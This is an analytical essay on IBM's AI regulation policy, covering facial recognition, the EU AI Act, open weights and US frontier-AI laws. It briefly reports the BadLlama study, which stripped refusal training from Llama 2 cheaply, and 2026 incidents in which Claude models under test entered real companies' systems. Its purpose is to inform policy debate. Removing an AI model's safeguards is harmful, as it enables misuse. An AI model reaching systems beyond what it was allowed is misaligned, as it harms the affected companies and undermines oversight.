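In a more recent poll, YouGov's *Industry Regulation* (2026), 59% of American adult citizens wanted AI to be much more regulated and another 20% somewhat more. This doesn't contradict IBM's figure, since someone who wants much more regulation could still want it aimed at particular uses. But it does suggest that the public cares about the amount of regulation, which IBM's main question didn't cover.

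### Who should carry the duties

IBM sells mostly to other organisations, so it will often be the provider of a system that its customer operates, and it gains when duties fall on the operator. Brody and Carville (2020), in *The next frontier in tech policy*, quoted Chris Padilla, then IBM's vice president for government affairs, warning that refusing to engage would bring "more of a prescriptive, top-down regulation." He also thought that complying with standards could become a selling point and lower a company's legal liability.

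There is still a good case for IBM's position. The employer decides whether the CV tool ranks or rejects, where to set the cut-off, and whether a recruiter looks at the low scorers. A vendor with hundreds of customers can't supervise those choices. If the law made the vendor responsible for all of them, it might have to design every product for its most careless customer, or stop selling to small customers.

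But if the vendor trained the model on CVs from firms that mostly hired men, the employer may not be able to discover the problem, let alone fix it. The principle that duties should follow control therefore gives the vendor substantial duties too. Hagemann and Leclerc partly accepted this, because they wanted every organisation in the chain to share responsibility for bias testing. A shared duty is easy to neglect, though, unless a rule or contract specifies who runs each test and who sees the result.

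### Facial recognition by use

Two months before the AI paper, Hagemann had applied the same approach to a harder case. He and Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy officer, signed IBM's *“Precision Regulation” and Facial Recognition* in November 2019. They opposed blanket bans and divided the technology into three kinds:

- Face detection finds a face in an image without identifying anyone, for example to count a crowd.
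- Facial authentication compares a face with one stored profile, as when a phone unlocks. This is one-to-one matching.
- Facial matching compares a face with many stored images, as when police look for a suspect. This is one-to-many matching.

The more faces that facial recognition software compares, the more false matches it is likely to make. Suppose it wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. A stranger who picks up a phone would have a one-in-a-million chance of unlocking it. The FBI can search about 640 million photographs, according to figures cited in *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology* (Selinger and Hartzog, 2020). At the same error rate, one search of them all would produce about 640 false matches on average. A rule that suits a phone may therefore be far too weak for a police database.

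Montgomery and Hagemann ruled out any use of facial recognition for mass surveillance or racial profiling, and wanted providers held responsible for supplying matching systems to regimes known for abusing human rights. They proposed that organisations should generally need a person's consent to authenticate their face, and that social media platforms should need express opt-in consent before scanning users' photos. The United States would add facial recognition, especially one-to-many systems, to its export control list. Police would have to publish regular reports on their use of the technology and have people check its results at appropriate points.

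Some of these proposals are hard law. Export controls are binding, the Justice Department or state attorneys general would mandate the police reports, and companies that ignored the consent rules would face "the full force of regulatory enforcement." The facial-recognition paper is therefore tougher than the general AI paper that followed it, perhaps because it deals with a few identifiable uses.

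### The case for a ban

Errors are the most familiar reason to ban police use of facial recognition. Selinger and Hartzog describe how Detroit police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 and held him for almost 30 hours. Better software and more careful officers could prevent many such arrests. But they mainly argue that perfect accuracy could make matters worse, because police would use a reliable system more often. People who know that the state can identify everyone at a protest or a mosque may stay away, even if it never misidentifies anyone.

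Selinger and Hartzog (2019) also reject consent as a safeguard. In *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance*, they argue that individuals can't understand the risks well enough to agree to them, and that individual choices can't protect the shared interest in going about unrecognised. In IBM's example of a shop sign that guesses the age and sex of passers-by, Montgomery and Hagemann would have the shop display a notice so that people can "simply walk away." That is easy at one shop, but much harder if every shop in town has the same sign.

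Montgomery and Hagemann reply that bans sweep up harmless and valuable uses, such as finding missing children or identifying disaster victims. San Francisco gave them a good example within weeks. According to Engadget's *San Francisco loosens facial recognition ban to allow newer iPhones* (2019), the city had to amend its ban on government use because it covered staff phones with Face ID. But the amendment was simple, and staff still may not use the feature. The mistake shows that legislators need to define a ban carefully, as they would also need to do with precision regulation.

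Some evidence also suggests that police use has benefits. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), a trial of fixed live cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. The police also reported a 10.5% fall in crime there from the year before. Crime might have fallen anyway, so the arrests are the better evidence, though the worry about protesters remains.

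The two sides are closer than they may seem. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, wants to ban government use of facial recognition but would allow private use with strict opt-in consent. Its proposed ban targets a particular user, which fits the logic of precision regulation. Montgomery and Hagemann had already ruled out mass surveillance, and much of the disagreement is about whether ordinary police matching should be ruled out too.

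Hartzog raises a deeper objection in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*. He argues that even harmless uses accustom people to the technology and make mass surveillance nearly inevitable. If he is right, regulating each use separately will fail, because the permitted uses weaken resistance to the forbidden ones. Britain's growing use of police cameras shows that surveillance can expand once it starts, but it doesn't show that unlocking phones with a face caused the expansion.

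### IBM's withdrawal and the British contract

On 8 June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress in a letter that the company no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software. Hagemann's name isn't on the letter. Krishna called for a national dialogue on "whether and how" police should use the technology, whereas Montgomery and Hagemann had discussed only how they should use it. Krishna also wanted vendors and users to share responsibility for bias testing, and wanted the testing audited and the results published.

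The withdrawal is in tension with IBM's advice to governments, since the company gave up a whole category of product after telling legislators not to ban one. It can still be consistent with regulating technology by use. A company that sells general-purpose software has little idea what each customer will do with it, and may reasonably accept only contracts where it knows the customer and the purpose.

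In June 2023 IBM won such a contract. The Home Office's award notice (2023) describes a five-stage platform for matching biometric records, starting with fingerprints, then faces for immigration, and finally "facial matching for law enforcement." In a correction, the Home Office valued the contract at £54.7 million before tax. Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* reported that campaigners from Black Lives Matter UK and Amnesty International considered the contract incompatible with the company's promises. IBM replied that the platform isn't a tool for mass surveillance because it compares suspects with a database and can't take in video.

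IBM's defence is consistent with the wording of the 2020 letter, but it depends on the meaning of "general purpose." IBM never specifically defined the term, as Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear* points out. The British platform also does one-to-many matching. Shepardson's (2020) *IBM Says U.S. Should Adopt New Export Controls on Facial Recognition Systems* reports that in September 2020 IBM sought export limits on the type of system most likely to be used for mass surveillance or racial profiling, and that Padilla singled out one-to-many systems. A company that writes its own rule about acceptable uses also gets to interpret it, and outsiders cannot appeal.

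The algorithm for Britain's new national police matching service comes from another company, Idemia. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) summarises independent tests that found settings that give high accuracy without significant differences between demographic groups. Fairness therefore depends partly on the settings, and the police have a large influence on those. For the existing national database, a chief constable sets the matching threshold for all forces, as the Home Office minister Sarah Jones told Parliament in *Police: Biometrics* (2026). A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more real ones. The vendor can't make that choice for the police, which supports putting duties on the user.

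That database shows what can happen when the user has control but little outside scrutiny. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Home Office tests in 2022 found more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups. Police ran more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late 2025. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, said in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing nobody had told the office sooner, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

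In November 2026 the Home Office announced plans for a law on police facial recognition, independent bias tests, a legal code of practice, and a watchdog that could in extreme cases seek a court injunction against a force. The plans regulate the technology by use and include an enforcer, which Hagemann and Leclerc's proposal lacked. The promised code is also close to something Hagemann had endorsed. In 2019 he and Montgomery cited the British Information Commissioner's call for a binding code on live facial recognition as an example of precision regulation.

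## Regulating uses or models: the EU AI Act, open models and licensing

IBM drew a broader principle from precision regulation, which was that governments should regulate the applications of AI, not the underlying technology. This is easy to apply to a CV-screening tool, which has one use. It became harder after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because people can adapt the foundation model behind a chatbot to thousands of uses, most of which its developer can't foresee. Legislators had to decide whether such a model needs its own rules.

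### Who speaks for IBM

Christina Montgomery, who had signed the facial-recognition paper with Hagemann, argued for the principle before a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. Montgomery (2023) pointed out that people use wrenches to build both desks and aeroplanes, but the rules for those products aren't mainly about the wrench. She wanted Congress to regulate AI the same way. At the same hearing, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that the government might combine licensing and testing for models above a "crucial threshold of capabilities," according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump (2023). Montgomery later argued in The Hill that a new AI regulator would take years to set up and would overlap with existing agencies. In her view, AI's risk to society arises "at the point where it touches people."

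Montgomery, Francesca Rossi and Joshua New wrote IBM's *What policymakers need to know about foundation models*. They asked for transparency, flexible rules, different treatment for different business models, and careful study of emerging risks. They wanted regulation to focus on whoever deploys a system. New also wrote the company's December 2023 post against licensing. Hagemann is not a named author of any of these.

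His own remarks from his IBM years are sparse. In an online talk to the engineering society ASME, apparently in 2020, he called soft law the new norm for governing technology and encouraged standards bodies to comment publicly on AI rules. He said of regulating AI, "Once the genie is out of the bottle, it's tough to put back in." He has also discussed AI and quantum computing on a podcast of the trade association ITI, but the episode description doesn't indicate his position. He seems to have published nothing under his own name on foundation models, licensing or open weights since 2021. As IBM's global lead for AI policy, he probably helped shape the company's views, but those views are not evidence of his own.

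### How the AI Act came to cover models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, mostly followed the principle IBM wanted. It sorted AI systems by use. A few uses, such as social scoring by governments, would be illegal. High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, would have to meet requirements on data, documentation and human oversight. Chatbot providers would have to make sure users knew they were talking to a machine, and most other software would face no new duties.

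IBM (2021) welcomed the approach in its submission to the Commission and supported the bans, but asked for changes, mainly that the law exclude suppliers of models. It had more success with its requests on points of detail.

| IBM's request in 2021 | The final Act (2024) |
|---|---|
| Suppliers of pre-trained models and software tools should not count as providers | Developers of general-purpose models have their own duties |
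| A customer who turns an existing system into a high-risk one should take on the provider's duties | Largely accepted |
| Not every human-resources tool should be high-risk | Some narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt, but tools that profile applicants are not |
| Data should meet industry standards, since nobody can guarantee error-free data | Data must be free of errors "to the best extent possible" |
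| Authorities should not be able to demand source code | They can, if they need it and other checks have proved insufficient |
| The rules should take more than 24 months to apply, so that certification bodies can hire and train staff and standards are ready | 24 months for most rules, 36 for AI in certain regulated products |

The EU AI Act came to cover models in stages, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). Under the French presidency in 2022, the Council, which represents member states, wanted some duties for general-purpose AI that customers might use for high-risk purposes. The Czech presidency wanted to apply all the high-risk duties to such AI. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed obligations for foundation models regardless of risk category.

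France, Germany and Italy resisted that November. According to Agence Europe, they argued that the risk lay in applications and that a code of conduct, without sanctions at first, should govern the models. Technology trade associations made a similar complaint in BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023). By contrast, RCG, a group that studies global catastrophes, asked in its position paper *AI Act Trilogue* for especially strict rules for frontier models, with no exemption for open-source ones.

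The compromise sets two levels of duties. Developers of what the Act calls general-purpose AI models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless their models pose systemic risk.

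The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the total is

operations ≈ 6 × N × T,

where N is the number of parameters in the model and T is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations and falls below the line. With 20 trillion tokens it takes 1.2 × 10^25 and falls above it. Nobody thinks a model becomes dangerous at exactly that point. The threshold picks out models that deserve a closer look, and a developer can try to show that its model doesn't belong among them. The Commission can also add a model that falls below the line.

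IBM's *What is the Artificial Intelligence Act of the European Union* acknowledges that its Granite models count as general-purpose models, but they are small. Granite 3.0 8B, from 2024, has about 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 12 trillion tokens, which puts its training compute at roughly a seventeenth of the threshold. The heaviest duties therefore fall mostly on other companies. IBM still has an interest in those duties because it also offers customers open models from other developers, including Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which exceeded the threshold.

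IBM welcomed Parliament's approval of the Act in March 2024, and Montgomery praised its risk-based approach in the company's announcement (IBM 2024). By September, IBM (2024) was asking European governments to focus on making the law work instead of adding to it, and wanted AI companies closely involved in drafting the codes that would fill in the details.

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties on general-purpose models began to apply a year later. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025, as part of a wider effort to lighten regulation, the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under that proposal, the use-based rules IBM favoured could start more than two years after the model rules it had tried to avoid.

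### Do the model rules fit a risk-based law?

Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, makes a more careful case for IBM's principle in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argues that the EU AI Act's rules for models depart from the Act's own approach. Risk depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and both depend on where and how people use a system. A duty that applies to a model regardless of its use skips that assessment of risk.

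The argument is more convincing against some of the duties than others. A hospital that builds a triage tool on someone else's model needs to know roughly what went into the model and where it tends to fail, and usually only the developer can supply that information. The documentation duties therefore make it easier to regulate the hospital's use. The buyer of the CV-screening tool had the same problem, because it can't correct flaws in training data it has never seen.

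The systemic-risk duties need a different justification because they apply even if no hospital ever buys the model. They make sense only if a model can be dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it.

### IBM's case for open weights

IBM's opposition to licensing and its support for open-weight models are closely connected. A regulator that licenses a model will probably want the power to suspend it or order repairs. A company can comply with such an order if the model runs only on its own servers, but not if it has published the weights, because other people have copies. Strict licence conditions could therefore amount to a ban on publishing weights, even if the law doesn't mention them.

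In late 2023 IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development. O'Brien (2023) of the Associated Press contrasted the group with companies that favoured closed models. New's post, which Futurum Group's *The Push for Open Systems* quotes at length, argued that licensing would restrict competition and innovation, and even harm safety. He wanted the same rules for an application whether its underlying model was open or closed.

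The worry is that licensing would burden small developers more than large ones. If approval cost $5 million, for example, it would add 10% to the cost of a $50 million training project but only 0.5% to a $1 billion one. A threshold like Altman's would spare most small companies, but not a start-up trying to catch up with the leaders, which is the kind of company that competition policymakers ought to care about.

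By 2025 IBM had condensed its position into three tenets, according to the Daily Tribune (2025) in the Philippines. IBM held that governments should regulate the risk of AI and not its algorithms, hold its creators and deployers accountable instead of making them immune to liability, and support open innovation instead of licensing. The tenet on liability fits poorly with IBM's record. In 2020 Hagemann and Leclerc had suggested a liability safe harbour, and a year later IBM asked that suppliers of pre-trained models not count as providers.

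IBM made its boldest case for openness after Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, so that defenders could use it first. In *Open Source, After Mythos* (2026), Rob Thomas, who runs IBM's software business, accepted that the risks were real but argued that security improves "more often through scrutiny than through concealment," as it has with open-source software, and that a few companies shouldn't monopolise knowledge of such systems.

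The analogy with software works only partly. A programmer who reads open-source code can find the faulty line and send everyone a correction. Nobody can read billions of model weights that way, though outsiders who hold them can run experiments that a closed service wouldn't permit. IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* describes an example of the control developers gain, its vLLM-Hook software. But a correction protects only those who install it, and an attacker who prefers the faulty version can keep it.

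In July 2026, IBM and 24 other organisations conceded part of this point in an open letter to American policymakers, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They acknowledged that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control," but opposed a ban because defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They added that closed models can leak, and that depending on a few of them creates single points of failure. Microsoft, which had taken the opposing side in 2023, also signed.

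Thomas also openly made a commercial argument. When the basic layer of a technology is free, profits move to companies that know how to apply it, and IBM sells that kind of help. Wladawsky-Berger (2023), who once led IBM's work on the open-source operating system Linux, discusses critics who think companies use the language of openness as a "rhetorical wand" to protect their market position. The same suspicion applies to closed developers, who would gain if a licence kept out their cheaper rivals, though neither side's motive shows whether its arguments are right.

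### The reply from people worried about catastrophe

Markus Anderljung and colleagues set out much of the opposing case in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that safeguards are hard to make reliable, and that a model can spread beyond anyone's control. They proposed safety standards with official oversight and treated licensing as one way to enforce them.

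The first of these problems is the most direct challenge to Montgomery's wrench comparison. Governments control enriched uranium and smallpox samples at the source because they are too dangerous to regulate only by how buyers use them. A model that can break into well-defended computer networks may be more like a smallpox sample than a wrench. In the 2026 incidents in which Claude models entered real companies' systems, the models were still being tested, so there was no customer use to regulate.

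IBM could answer that testing is a use, and that giving a powerful model unrestricted access to the internet is a high-risk one. That would be reasonable, but it would remove much of the principle's content. If testing counts as a use, training might too, and then a rule about uses can do anything a rule about models can.

*BadLlama* (2023) demonstrated the danger of publishing weights. Pranav Gade and colleagues took a version of Meta's Llama 2 that refuses harmful requests and trained the refusals out of it for less than $200. A developer that keeps its weights private can watch for such attempts and close the user's account. Hagemann's genie metaphor fits published weights better than it fits a bad regulation, which a legislature can repeal.

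Safety advocates also doubt that voluntary promises will survive competition. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework and said it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached conditions, including that it publicly acknowledge the change, and a company has some reason not to accept restrictions that its rivals don't. But a voluntary standard can weaken this way even when nobody breaks it. A legal duty on every developer would remove that excuse, at least among companies the law covers.

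None of these critics seems to have answered Hagemann by name, and few single out IBM, whose models are well behind the frontier. Their criticism still applies to IBM's position because IBM makes the argument they reject.

### Marginal risk and resilience

Supporters of open models reply that a model should be judged only by the danger it adds to what already exists. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed comparing an open model with what people could already do using closed models or ordinary tools such as search engines. Suppose criminals carry out 100 serious intrusions a year with existing tools and would carry out 130 with a newly published model, but security teams using the same model would prevent 20 of those. The model's marginal harm is 10 intrusions a year, which the benefits of publishing it could outweigh.

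Kapoor and Bommasani, with Arvind Narayanan, took the argument further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but expect people and organisations to determine how fast its effects arrive. They call societal resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience also offers protection when someone steals a model or a foreign company publishes one, which an American licence could not prevent. According to EconoTimes' *IBM CEO Says Open-Weight Models Could Handle 80% of All Tokens* (2026), IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, puts China about six months ahead in open-weight models. If he is right, stopping American companies from publishing such models would leave much of the market to Chinese ones.

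This is probably the best argument against relying on licences, but it is weaker as an argument against controlling models at all. Defenders can patch software within days of learning about a flaw, but preparing for a new pathogen takes much longer, and some losses are permanent. Even in computer security, resilience takes time. Anthropic restricted Mythos to give defenders that time, which they would not have had if the weights had been published at once.

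### From promises to duties

In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest AI models, partly because it did not take into account whether a model would be deployed in a high-risk setting. That objection was in line with IBM's position. Newsom then turned to a group of experts, whose final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended an approach of "trust but verify" without endorsing any particular bill. The AI Alliance had responded to their draft by stressing the benefits of open models.

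SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, turned promises that leading developers had already made into legal duties. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report critical incidents, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

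None of the three states has a licensing regime that requires permission to build or release a model. But all three regulate developers of powerful models regardless of what the models are for, which IBM had advised against. The company's resistance was partly indirect. The Verge's *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill* reports that the AI Alliance, whose members include IBM, wrote to New York lawmakers in June 2025 to oppose the bill, though IBM may not have agreed with every line of the letter.

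The state laws follow Hagemann's 2017 procedure quite closely. Companies wrote their own safety practices, officials watched for a few years, and legislators then made the practices binding. The revenue threshold also addresses much of the concern about small developers. The remaining weakness is that each company still writes its own framework and can promise little in it. An auditor can check whether the company kept its commitments, but auditing alone won't make them demanding.

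### IBM and Amodei in 2026

In Axios' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy*, from October 2025, Krishna said he was sorry that Congress had rejected a moratorium on state AI laws. He favoured federal legislation, but when asked what it should contain, he pointed to existing laws on fraud and consumer protection. His position had moved by May 2026, when he accepted government security reviews of models in Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*, provided that officials finished them within days or weeks.

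CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that the Trump administration briefly considered licensing the most powerful models. Its order of 2 June 2026 instead creates a 30-day window in which companies may voluntarily submit frontier models, according to German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026). Krishna (2026) applauded the order in *IBM Statement on A.I. Executive Order*. In an interview transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Arvind Krishna on AI regulation*, he said that light guardrails should let the government step in when it has "some evidence that something may be too dangerous."

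Krishna's standard is close to Hagemann's in 2016, when Hagemann wanted officials to intervene once harm was realistic enough. Krishna's standard also departs from the principle of regulating only uses, because a government that reviews a model before release is judging what the model can do.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for much more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). IBM had earlier made a similar complaint, that licensing protects the leading companies.

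Anthropic's own draft legislation had been milder. In October, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would have let the government block a model only if it proved in court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates thought this too weak. Anthropic promised to rewrite a separate provision that would have overridden some state laws.

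Amodei and Krishna both accept that a government may sometimes stop a dangerous model, but they differ over how officials would find out about one. Under the June order, officials depend on companies to volunteer their models, and a company with alarming test results has the most reason not to. Amodei would make the tests compulsory and start them before release, because a model can help build its successor without ever reaching a customer. IBM's *Government and Regulatory Affairs* page calls for regular audits of algorithms to protect privacy and prevent discrimination, but it has no proposal for frontier models.
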